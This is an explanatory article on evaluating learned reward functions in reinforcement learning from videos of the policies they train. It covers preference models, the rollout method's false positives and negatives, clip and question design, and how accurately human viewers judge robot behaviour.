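# Judging a Learned Reward from Videos of the Policies It Trains

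## Learned rewards, the policies they train and the clips people watch

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. In a video game the reward can be the score, but a household robot has no score, and a formula that an engineer writes for it often leaves out something people care about. One remedy is to show people examples of the agent's behaviour, ask which they prefer, and infer a reward from their answers. The usual way to check whether the inferred reward is good is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does, often on video.

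A robot arm that has to open the middle drawer in a set illustrates all the parts. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this task with a simulated arm and then with a real one. At each moment, the arm and drawers are in some state (joint angles, drawer positions) and the arm takes some action. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. One run of the policy produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions. A *reward function* scores each step, and the trajectory's *return* is the sum of those scores. (Formal definitions often give later steps a little less weight.) The goal of training is a policy with a high average return, since the same policy can produce a different trajectory each time it runs. A *clip* is a video of all or part of a trajectory.

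The *true reward* scores behaviour according to what people really want. Luo and colleagues could write one down because their simulator measures exactly how far each drawer has moved. An attempt succeeds if the arm opens the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. Benchmarks usually have a true reward like this. Outside benchmarks, people use a *learned reward*, which is inferred from human feedback, because they cannot write down the true one.

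### From answers to a reward

Suppose nobody can measure the drawers. The arm begins with a random policy and flails. Software cuts short clips from its trajectories and shows them in pairs to a person, who says which clip is better. Each recorded answer is a *preference label*. The software fits a reward function to the labels, the arm trains on it and flails a little less, and the new behaviour supplies new clips. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran these stages in parallel, so labels kept arriving while the policy trained.

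Turning answers into numbers takes an assumption about how people answer. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things by paired comparison. Add up the learned reward over each of the two clips and call the sums $R_1$ and $R_2$. The model then puts the chance that a person prefers clip 1 at

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

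which is the clip's exponentiated summed reward divided by the total for both clips. Say that in clip 1 the arm grips the middle handle and starts to pull, and the rewards sum to 2, while in clip 2 it hovers beside the handle and they sum to 1. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, the chance is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Sums of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal sums give 50%.

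To fit the reward function, the software adjusts it until the formula assigns high probability to the answers people actually gave. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.31 if the person picked the gripping clip and 1.31 if they picked the hovering one. In the second case, the next adjustment shrinks the gap between the two sums. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that the person could not compare. They also allowed for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, which would lower the 73% to about 71%.

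Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, call the model's assumption about human error limiting, though they still use the model to simulate human answers. For labels from a language model, they switched to a rule without noise, under which the option with the larger sum always wins. An option with a sum of 2 would then have a 100% chance of winning, whether the other option's sum was 1 or 1.9.

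Under either rule, the labels constrain the reward only where there were clips to compare. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that neural-network rewards can give spuriously high scores to situations that the training trajectories rarely covered. If the arm never touched the upper drawer in any clip, the learned reward for touching it depends largely on chance in the fitting.

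The reward function can take different forms. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks that took the agent's observations as input and, in the robot tasks, its actions as well. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, adapted a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, to estimate frame by frame how far the robot in a video has progressed on a written instruction. They trained it on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. Part of the training used comparisons between trajectories, which they constructed without further human labelling, for instance by reversing part of a successful video and marking the original as better.

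A learned reward can also be ordinary program code. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write the reward functions. For the drawer task, such code might add a point for every centimetre the middle drawer slides out and subtract one for every collision. An engineer can read this code, unlike a large network, but reading it is not enough to know what behaviour it will produce.

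### Two uses of video

People watch video at two points in this process. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the viewer may look at two clips and pick one.

During training, people watch clips to produce labels. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips one to two seconds long, and with about 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. Each label covers a moment of behaviour and could be wrong without much harm, because the reward is fitted to hundreds of them. The clips came from policies at every stage of competence, including very poor ones.

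After training, viewers use videos to judge the finished policy as a whole, and that policy is normally fairly competent. No score for backflips existed, so Christiano and colleagues stated the goal in plain language and presented videos of the agent attempting it.

The Bradley-Terry formula is also used in this second way, which adds to the confusion. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators at seven universities to run two robot policies one after the other, without knowing which was which, and say which did better. They ranked seven policies from 612 such comparisons, using an extended version of the formula that accounts for some tasks being harder than others. Each score applies to a whole policy, much as a chess rating applies to a player. The researchers were not learning a reward function, and their ranking can't be used to score a single step of an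 arm's movement.

One procedure can also combine the two uses. Yu and colleagues, for example, fed people's choices among videos of trained policies back to the language model that was writing the rewards. Even then, people choosing between two videos are comparing policies, and any conclusion about the rewards that trained those policies requires a further inference.

### The rollout method and its errors

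Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call that inference the *rollout method*. A researcher trains a policy to optimise the learned reward, then examines runs ("rollouts") of that policy. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe two ways to examine the policy. A researcher can compute its return under the true reward if that reward is available. Otherwise, as in almost all practical uses of reward learning, a person can look at the policy's behaviour on the target task.

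Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list several concerns about judging a learned reward from the policy it trains. The result depends on the training algorithm, the size of the policy network, the amount of computation and other settings, and researchers do not know which of these matter most. The evaluation also relies on human approval, just as the training did, so errors in the two tend to coincide. If the camera angle makes a gripper hovering in front of a handle look as though it is holding the handle, people will reward the hovering in the short clips and approve of it again in the final video.

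Even if viewers never misread a clip, the method can reject a good reward or accept a bad one. Gleave and colleagues use the term *false negative* for a good reward that looks bad because training failed to optimise it. For example, a reward might give the arm one point when the middle drawer is open and nothing otherwise. This captures the task perfectly, but an arm that starts out moving at random may never open the drawer, so it has no points to learn from. Viewers then see a video of the arm flailing and vote the reward down.

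Christiano and colleagues ran into a mild version of this with Enduro, an Atari driving game. An agent exploring at random seldom gets past other cars, and agents trained on the game's own score did worse than one trained on human comparisons, because the people labelling gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Someone judging the rewards by the resulting play would have rated the true reward below the learned one. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that when rollouts miss the goal, it is often unclear whether the reward is wrong or training failed to find a good policy for it. It is hard to tell which from the video alone.

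A *false positive* is a bad reward that looks good. It's the more worrying error because people don't investigate a policy that seems to work. It happens when the learned reward matches the true one on the behaviour the trained policy shows but differs elsewhere. Gleave and colleagues give a minimal example. An agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The person ranks A over B over C, but the reward learned from that person ranks A over C over B. Both rankings put A first, so the agent goes to A and the person sees what they hoped to see. If A becomes unreachable, a correct reward would send the agent to B, but the learned one sends it to C, the outcome the person likes least.

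In the drawer task, let A be the middle drawer open, B all the drawers left as they were, and C the upper drawer open. The correct ranking is A, B, C, but a reward that treats opening any drawer as partial progress will rank them A, C, B. It ranks A correctly against both B and C, and gets only B against C wrong. As long as the middle drawer slides freely, a well-trained arm opens it every time, so showing more videos to more viewers would not expose the mistake. If the middle drawer is locked, the arm opens the upper one instead.

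Luo and colleagues found something close to this in a reward that people use. The Robometer model scored openings of the wrong drawer well above most other failures. When they trained a simulated arm against it, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from about 17%, and openings of the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from about 14%. This case is less clear-cut than the A, B, C example, because the trained arm still failed often and opened the wrong drawer in about a quarter of its runs. A viewer with twenty clips would probably have noticed the fault, but a viewer with one clip of a success, or a team that tracked only the success rate, would have been pleased with the result.

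Michaud and colleagues give a cleaner example in a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal block. They fitted a reward to examples that included the true score, which is much easier than learning from human labels, but the learned reward was still high whenever no goal block was visible. In the original grid that is nearly the same as success, because an agent that reaches the block covers it. Policies trained on this reward earned almost the same true returns as policies trained on the real one, even in a variant with two goals, where the learned reward's outputs were badly off. Michaud and colleagues then imagined a grid with an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. Under the learned reward, the agent would go straight to that object and earn a true return of zero.

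Gleave and colleagues concluded that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, is predictive only for the transitions (the individual steps from one state to the next) that occur during testing. They proposed measuring the distance between reward functions directly instead. It also matters which policy appears in the video. McKinney and colleagues showed that a policy trained alongside its reward, while new labels were still coming in, can behave well even when a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward fails to learn the same behaviour.

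A single verdict on a video of the trained arm therefore combines answers to three questions. The first is whether people like the behaviour, which viewers can judge directly, at least for the runs they see. The second is whether training found a policy that scores highly under the learned reward. The policy's return under that reward is better evidence of this than the video, though a low return may only mean that training needed longer. The third is whether the reward ranks other behaviour correctly. For the arm, that depends on how the reward scores a set of untouched drawers compared with an open upper drawer, and a video of the middle drawer sliding open provides no evidence about this.

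## Choosing the clips and wording the question

Anyone who asks people to vote on videos has to decide how long the clips run, which moments they show, what appears on screen besides the action, and how to word the question. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from collecting preference labels during training. Later studies still model their instructions on the protocol that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. That protocol suits labelling well, but parts of it are wrong for judging a finished policy.

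### Clip length

Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari games. Their contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so even an Atari run with 5,500 comparisons took only about five hours of human time.

Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips at which the time people took to answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length. With very short clips, labellers spent a while working out what was going on.

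They also found that longer clips helped the reward function more per clip but less per frame. This is probably because a choice between two clips carries one bit of information, however long the clips are. A longer clip gives the viewer more context, which makes that bit more reliable, but the software has to spread it over more frames. If a viewer prefers a ten-second clip of the drawer-opening arm, the label doesn't show whether they preferred it for the grip in the third second or the pull in the eighth.

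Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips rather than single frames or whole trajectories. On the robot tasks, single frames would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result. Whole trajectories, which earlier researchers had used, took longer to compare. With short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that earlier work, in less than ten times the human time.

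The right length also depends on the task. In Qbert, an Atari game about hopping across coloured blocks, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that the short clips were confusing. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked people to rate clips of the one-legged Hopper robot. They allowed up to 200 steps per clip, because 50 were too few to judge the behaviour and much longer clips make reward learning harder. For Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, they showed the whole episode (one complete run of the task) because it lasted only 50 steps.

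The viewing time for a given number of steps varies by task. The 1.5-second clips from 2017 covered 15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) gave 16 participants pole-balancing tasks in which 50 steps lasted about two seconds.

Clip length was a further problem for Hopper, because an episode could end early when the robot failed. Short clips tended to show failures and long ones successes, so a viewer could have rated many of them fairly well by duration alone. Similarly, a reward function that gave the same positive amount for every step would put many of these clips in the right order while containing no information about hopping. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks because the ending itself reveals part of the goal.

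### Which moments, and from which start

Christiano and colleagues used software to choose which pairs of clips to show labellers. It fitted three reward functions to different samples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and kept those on which the three functions' predictions differed most. Labels for these pairs should be especially informative, although in some tasks this selection did worse than choosing at random. The timing of the clips also mattered. When the labels came only from the beginning of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

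Kharyal and colleagues used another selection method in their experiments with simulated ratings. Their software picked a recent run, then took either a random stretch of it or the stretch with the highest predicted return, with equal probability. Both methods make sense for collecting labels, which are most useful where the learned reward is uncertain or where the policy is heading. But they produce a skewed sample of the policy's behavior, so someone who saw only those clips could not estimate how often the policy succeeds.

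Where a clip starts also matters. The 2017 clips generally began in different states, so one Atari clip might open on a later level, with more lives left, than another. Christiano and colleagues told labellers to ignore how the agent had got there and judge only the events in the clip. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, labellers were to count that as average play, but to treat any clip that might include a frame of it dying as definitely bad.

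This rule also fits the Bradley-Terry model, which compares the rewards summed within each clip. People left to themselves may answer a different question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, illustrate this with a vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose two clips start from the same place, ten moves from the goal:

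- In clip 1 the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. Its rewards sum to −1, and the goal is now 13 moves away.
- In clip 2 it makes three moves towards the goal and finds no coins. Its rewards sum to −3, and the goal is seven moves away.

Clip 1 has the higher sum. But if the vehicle drives straight to the goal afterwards, it finishes with 36 points after clip 1 and 40 after clip 2. The *regret*, or shortfall from the best achievable total, is 4 for clip 1 and 0 for clip 2, so a viewer who thinks about where the vehicle is heading will choose clip 2. Software that fits the reward as if people compare sums will draw the wrong conclusion from that choice. Since both clips contain three moves, it can only attribute the choice to the coins, so it will lower the fitted reward for a coin.

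Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. The 2017 instruction to judge only what happens in the clip encourages labellers to choose by summed reward.

### What the viewer sees

There is less evidence about the camera. Christiano and colleagues had a simulated pendulum that sometimes left the screen, so they told labellers that a pendulum they could see, and that had not fallen, was better than one they couldn't see. As a result, the labels also rewarded staying on screen.

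Playback speed can also change a judgement. Kharyal and colleagues told participants that slow, controlled movements of the Reacher arm were better than fast, unstable ones. Muslimani and Taylor warned theirs that a pole spinning in full circles was usually worse than one that barely moved. Slowing a clip down could make either fault look like good behaviour, so both clips in a pair need to run at the same speed, and viewers should know if that speed isn't real time.

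Muslimani and Taylor showed the two clips one after the other, so the viewer had to remember the first. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) played its clips side by side, which makes timing easier to compare but splits the viewer's attention. Both studies allowed unlimited replays.

Whoever prepares the clips also has to decide what to hide. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven of their Atari games, as well as the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, because a network could have learned to read the score instead of evaluating the play. Human viewers can take the same shortcut if the score stays on screen.

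Cao and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately showed the numbers to five volunteers, who compared clips of a simulated arm opening a window with each clip's total reward printed above it. They were asked to avoid ties and to use the totals only as a "soft reference" when unsure. In ambiguous pairs, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a motion that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the numbers had not replaced the volunteers' own judgement. That may be right, but no second group compared the clips without the totals, so it's hard to say how much the totals influenced the other answers.

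Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that when they showed people each clip's summed reward or its regret, people's choices closely followed whichever quantity was displayed. They describe this as a proof of concept, since calculating either quantity requires the true reward. In practice, the only total available to display is the one computed from the learned reward, and showing it would encourage viewers to agree with the reward they are supposed to be checking.

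### The question

Christiano and colleagues asked people to pick the clip in which "better things happen", and explained what that meant for each task. For Hopper, the robot's centre moving right mattered most, and height broke ties. For Ant, a four-legged robot, standing upright came first and speed second. Before labelling an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because short clips make little sense to someone who doesn't know the game.

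Some of the criteria covered how to combine the moments in a clip. For Reacher, spending part of the clip close to the target and part far away counted as worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. This constrains the shape of the reward. If the penalty is the distance itself, one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 give a total penalty of 2, the same as two steps at distance 1. If the penalty is the squared distance, the totals are 4 and 2, which matches the instruction.

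Criteria like these can strongly affect the result. Christiano and colleagues also trained agents using a synthetic labeller, a program that answers comparisons from the true reward. On the Ant task, human labels worked significantly better than synthetic ones, apparently because people had been told to favour standing upright. In Enduro, labellers were told to reward passing other cars under one set of instructions and staying level with them under another, so the same pair of clips could get opposite labels.

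Muslimani and Taylor added example videos of good and bad behaviour, a chance to ask questions and a practice round. This preparation matters most when the viewers did not design the task. In the same paper, they surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms with people other than the authors.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the wording of the question and found that it moved people's answers towards the intended preference model, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings. Training people to apply a particular model worked much better in the task used for training. But when participants moved to a new task, their answers did not conform to one of the models, possibly because they were tired.

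### The permitted answers

The 2017 labellers could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell", which they were to use only if they were really confused. Muslimani and Taylor offered "equally preferable" but no separate way to report confusion. Without that option, a viewer who understood neither clip may mark them as equally good.

Labellers also make mistakes that have nothing to do with how close the clips are, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. Under this assumption, the predicted probability that a labeller picks even an overwhelmingly better clip is at most 95%, because half of the random answers go to the other clip. If the summed rewards differ by 10 and someone presses the wrong key, the penalty for that label is about 10 under the plain Bradley-Terry model but about 3 with the allowance for random answers, so the mistake distorts the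 fitted reward much less. The 10% is an assumption built into the software and doesn't measure how accurate the labellers were.

People choosing between two clips also can't indicate that both are bad, a limitation Kharyal and colleagues emphasise. They had people rate one clip at a time instead. Participants chose their own scale, could extend it downwards if they saw a worse clip, and were encouraged to skip a clip when they lacked confidence. The eight participants used between 4 and 12 levels. Those who completed a workload survey rated the overall burden at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. One person's 3 may be another's 6, so combining ratings across people requires care.

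In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected reasons along with choices. In each of 350 comparisons, a person chose between two runs of a simulated off-road robot and ticked one or more labels such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". They trained a network to predict both the choice and the reasons, then added its output, with a small weight, to a hand-written task reward.

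To see what the reasons contributed, Nayak and colleagues also trained versions without them and versions with a penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards. They measured how often each resulting policy reached the goal safely and how often three annotators preferred its runs in a blind comparison.

| What the reward function learned from | Success, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
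|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and penalty | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and penalty | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons helped compared with using choices alone, but the penalty helped at least as much and required no extra work from the labeller. Adding reasons to the penalty raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other, so the case for using reason labels as training data is modest. They may be more useful in a final vote, where they can show that viewers preferred a policy for its smooth movement when the researcher cared about safety. However, a fixed menu will miss any reason that nobody thought to include.

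### Changing the protocol for a verdict

Several of these choices need to change when the aim is to judge finished policies. The clips should show whole episodes. Raters labeling two-second clips can reasonably ignore how the agent got into its situation, but a judgment of a finished policy should take that into account. If an arm knocks over a cup in the first second and then opens the drawer well, a rater who saw only the last two seconds would rate it highly.

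Both policies should also face the same starting conditions, or a viewer may be comparing an easy layout with a hard one. Nayak and colleagues gave each pair of runs the same start, goal and obstacles. Their robot's movements were partly random, so luck could still affect the comparison. Viewers therefore need to see more than one pair of episodes before they vote.

The viewer shouldn't know which policy is which, and each policy's position should vary at random from pair to pair. If people lean towards the left-hand clip when they can't decide, a policy that always appears on the left will get more votes than it should. In their blind comparison, Nayak and colleagues labelled the runs A and B, randomised which policy got which letter, and hid the reward values. Annotators could skip a pair, and the researchers matched letters to policies only afterwards.

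The question should also change. If the final viewers get the same checklist as the labelers, their vote mostly tests whether the policy follows the checklist, and anything it omits will be missing from both the labels and the final vote. A plain statement of the goal lets viewers object to problems the checklist omits, though they still need enough background to follow the clips.

Finally, researchers should draw the episodes at random, by a rule fixed before anyone looks at them. Suppose one policy succeeds in 60% of its runs and another in 30%. If a researcher records five runs of each and shows the best, the chosen clip will show a success 99% of the time for the first policy and 83% for the second. Choosing the best run shrinks the gap between them from 30 percentage points to 16, even though every clip is real.

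Choosing only successes has the same effect. To illustrate how their learned reward changed the robot's path, Nayak and colleagues showed only runs in which the robot reached the goal. This is a fair way to compare the shapes of paths, but it hides the difference in success rate between the policy trained on the task reward alone (67.5% of test runs) and the one with the learned reward added (77.5%).

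### When picked moments help

There is an experiment that seems to favour picking. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed an algorithm that picks the most important moments from an agent's runs and joins them into a short summary. It relies on *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a state $s$ is the gap between its best and worst actions $a$:

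$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, a player in an empty corridor might expect 900 points from one direction and 880 from the other, so the choice has an importance of 20. Next to a ghost, the two values might be 900 and 100, for an importance of 800. In the experiment, the algorithm selected the five most important moments from 50 simulated games and showed each within a 40-step clip to give viewers context. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, so that the summary doesn't show five nearly identical ghost chases.

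Amir and Amir showed people summaries of Pac-Man agents of differing skill and asked them to choose an agent to play on their behalf. People were significantly more likely to choose the better agent after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching random stretches of play or the first stretches. The diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS improved their choices further. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still used HIGHLIGHTS summaries as the baseline in its user study.

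This doesn't undermine the case for random episodes. The random clips in the experiment were short, and many short stretches of Pac-Man show only routine movement. A whole episode drawn at random includes its critical moments in their natural proportion. Participants also only had to say which agent was better. They didn't have to judge how often an agent gets into trouble, which five moments chosen for their high stakes can't show.

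A more serious problem for judging a learned reward is that the Q-values come from whatever reward the agent trained on. This did not matter in the Pac-Man experiment, where the game's score was what counted. But suppose the drawer arm's learned reward is the same for opening any drawer. The arm's Q-values will then be about the same for reaching towards the middle handle and the upper one, so the choice that matters most to the owner will add almost nothing to the importance score. The summary could therefore leave out the mistake that viewers need to see.

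Comparing two agents by their separate summaries can also mislead. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that the same states are likely to be important for both agents, such as the moment before reaching a goal. If the agents act alike in those states, their summaries can look similar even when one agent is far better overall. The paper instead builds the summary from situations in which the two agents disagree.

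Viewers also have to understand why they are seeing a clip. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) combined several criteria for choosing moments with a preference for variety, and found that people sometimes couldn't tell which part of the behaviour a clip was meant to highlight. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) tested how people infer the rest of a policy from a few examples. People reasoned differently in different contexts, and choosing examples to suit their reasoning could improve their predictions. No single selection method will therefore work best for every task and audience.

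Selected moments are still useful for finding faults, as long as they don't influence the vote. A researcher can first collect votes on random whole episodes, then show the same viewers the near-collisions, the failures and the points where the two policies diverge.

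## How accurate viewers are when the true score is known

When a simulator computes a true score, researchers can use it to check the viewers as well as the agents. They hide the score, ask people to choose between videos, and compare the choices with the score. Yu and colleagues, whose *ICPL* method has a language model write reward functions as code, ran such a test. They described some of the volunteers' choices in enough detail to show where the volunteers went wrong.

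### Picking the best of six videos

In each round, the language model wrote six reward functions, and software trained a policy on each. A volunteer watched videos of the six trained policies and picked the best and the worst. The language model then received the code behind both picks, with a record of how each reward component had changed during training, and wrote six new functions. After five rounds, the volunteer chose an overall winner from the five videos they had picked as best. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the rest takes four, so each round takes nine. Choosing the overall winner takes four more, for a total of 5 × 9 + 4 = 49 comparisons.

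Yu and colleagues also ran the procedure with a program that picked the policies with the highest and lowest true scores. In a third condition, the language model wrote 30 reward functions without any feedback. The table shows the true scores on five tasks (higher is better), with standard deviations over five repetitions in brackets.

| Task | No feedback | Choices by true score | Choices by people |
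|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.0410 (0.32) | −0.0195 (0.09) | −0.0183 (0.29) |
| Ant | 9.350 (2.35) | 12.040 (1.69) | 11.142 (0.37) |
| Humanoid | 8.306 (1.63) | 9.227 (0.93) | 8.392 (0.53) |
| ShadowHand | 9.476 (2.44) | 13.231 (1.88) | 10.740 (0.92) |
| AllegroHand | 23.876 (7.91) | 25.030 (3.72) | 24.134 (6.52) |

The quadcopter has to hover near a fixed point, and its score is minus its distance from that point. Ant and Humanoid have to run as fast as possible, and their score is the distance they gain. ShadowHand and AllegroHand are robot hands that turn an object to one target orientation after another, and their score is the number of consecutive successes.

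Human choices gave better results than no feedback on all five tasks. Yu and colleagues claim a gain on only three, presumably because the margins on Humanoid and AllegroHand are about 1%. The margin is 19% on Ant and 13% on ShadowHand, and the quadcopter's distance from its target fell by more than half.

Choosing by the true score worked better than choosing by eye on every task except the quadcopter, where the results were almost equal. On Ant, choosing by eye gave about two thirds of the improvement over no feedback that choosing by the true score gave. That share was a third on ShadowHand, just over a fifth on AllegroHand, and less than a tenth on Humanoid.

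These fractions are rough because each figure in the table is the best of five repetitions, which favors methods with erratic results. If the repetitions follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A typical Ant result would then be about 6.6 without feedback and 10.7 with human choices, a much wider gap than the table shows.

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reprinted the human and no-feedback figures in a later paper, *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, and called them averages. That can't be right for the quadcopter, whose score is never above zero. Five such scores averaging −0.0183 could have a standard deviation of at most about 0.04, but the table gives 0.29. The numbers are consistent with the score being the best of five instead.

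The no-feedback condition had another advantage, because *Extending Test-Time Scaling* used the true score to pick the best of that condition's 30 reward functions. In the human condition, a volunteer made the final pick in each repetition, and the true score only determined which of the five repetitions was reported.

The choice of language model probably had the opposite effect. According to the *ICPL* paper, GPT-4 wrote the rewards when a program made the choices, and the newer GPT-4o wrote them when people did. (The later paper names only GPT-4o.) The no-feedback figures come from the GPT-4 experiments, so part of the apparent benefit of human choices may come from the better model. People's choices usually led to lower scores than choices based on the true score, and that result looks worse for people because they had the newer model.

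Only five volunteers, aged 19 to 30, worked on these tasks. Two more worked on a jumping task that had no true score. More volunteers would have been hard to manage, because they waited several hours between rounds while the policies trained, and one experiment lasted two to three days.

### One round in detail

The paper's account of a single Humanoid round says more about how viewers judge than the final scores do. The volunteer saw six videos without their scores:

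| Policy | True score | What the volunteer concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.593 | Mostly spinning, rejected |
| 1 | 2.744 | Slower |
| 2 | 4.520 | Fastest, chosen as best |
| 3 | 0.192 | Mostly spinning, rejected |
| 4 | 2.517 | Slower |
| 5 | 5.937 | Slower than policy 2 |

The volunteer judged speed by how quickly each robot left the picture. A robot that runs straight across the picture leaves sooner than an equally fast one that runs at an angle. The robots in videos 2 and 5 ran in slightly different directions, so the volunteer wrongly thought policy 2 was faster.

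The chosen policy had 76% of the best available score, while a random pick from the six would have averaged 2.75, or 46%. Most of the improvement came from the easy decisions. Ruling out the two spinning robots raised the average for a random pick to 3.93, and also ruling out the two slower ones raised it to 5.23. The volunteer narrowed six candidates to two very well, but then chose the lower-scoring one.

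The same round looks much better when counted in pairs. The volunteer's conclusions put 13 of the 15 possible pairs in order, and 12 of those agree with the true scores. The only error was in the pair that decided the winner. An accuracy rate for viewers therefore means little unless we also know how far apart the policies were. A researcher could raise the rate to nearly 100% by including enough policies that are easy to judge, such as spinning robots.

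Over the five rounds, the volunteer's picks scored 4.521, 6.069, 6.814, 6.363 and 6.983. In the fourth round the volunteer again missed the best policy, choosing one that scored 6.363 over one that scored 6.813. Neither mistake did lasting harm, because the language model could still improve on the chosen reward in the next round. A similar mistake in a vote on finished policies could not be corrected in a later round.

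Yu and colleagues report that volunteers' picks matched the true score closely "in most cases", but they give no rate. They chose this example to illustrate possible errors, so it may be worse than usual.

### Tasks that people could not judge

The five tasks in the table are also a favourable selection. Yu and colleagues had tested nine tasks using the true score to make the choices. They dropped three from the human trials because the language model wrote a correct reward on its first attempt, which left nothing for feedback to improve. They dropped a fourth, a robot dog called Anymal, because people could not judge it from video.

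The simulator gave the dog random commands for its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning, and the score was minus the dog's error in following them. A viewer could see the dog walk but had no way to compare its movement with the commands. A gentle left turn, for example, could be exactly right for one command and completely wrong for another. A smooth walk would probably have won votes whether or not it followed the commands.

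The robot hands posed a similar problem, but the video showed the target orientation next to the object. A new target appeared each time the hand reached the old one, so volunteers could judge success partly by how often the target changed. They still found it hard to estimate how far the object was from its target at a given moment. An arrow showing each command might have made the dog's task possible to judge too, but Yu and colleagues did not try this.

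In 2017, Christiano and colleagues similarly removed the penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints) from the standard scores for their simulated robots, because a person watching cannot see torques. The published comparisons between people and true scores in both studies therefore cover tasks whose scores depend on things viewers could at least partly see. They provide little evidence of how people would do on tasks chosen without regard to what viewers can see.

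### What human labels were worth

Christiano and colleagues measured human judgement less directly, by comparing the performance of agents trained on labels from people with that of agents trained on labels from their synthetic labeller.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared 700 human labels per simulated robot task with 350, 700 and 1,400 error-free synthetic ones. Depending on the task, the human labels performed about as well as between 350 and 700 synthetic labels. On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels.

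Qbert and Enduro were exceptions. In Qbert, human labels failed, while synthetic labels eventually brought the agent close to the level it reached when trained on the game's own score. In Enduro, as on Ant, human labels worked better than synthetic ones.

None of this shows what share of the human answers were correct. How useful a label is also depends on when people supply it, and the contractors worked at an uneven pace, which could have concentrated their labels on a narrow range of situations. For two of the robots, one of the researchers did the labelling. Christiano and colleagues also ran each task only once with human labels, whereas they averaged the results for synthetic labels over five runs on the robots and three on Atari. A difference on any single task could therefore be luck, but human labels were generally somewhat less useful across many tasks.

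The kind of mistake a labeller makes also matters. Cao and colleagues simulated two unreliable labellers on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. One chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so most of its mistakes were on close pairs. An arm trained on its labels with a standard method succeeded in 71.8% of attempts. The other gave the wrong answer to a fixed share of questions, including obvious ones. The success rate was 16.0% when 10% of its answers were wrong and 2.3% when 15% were wrong.

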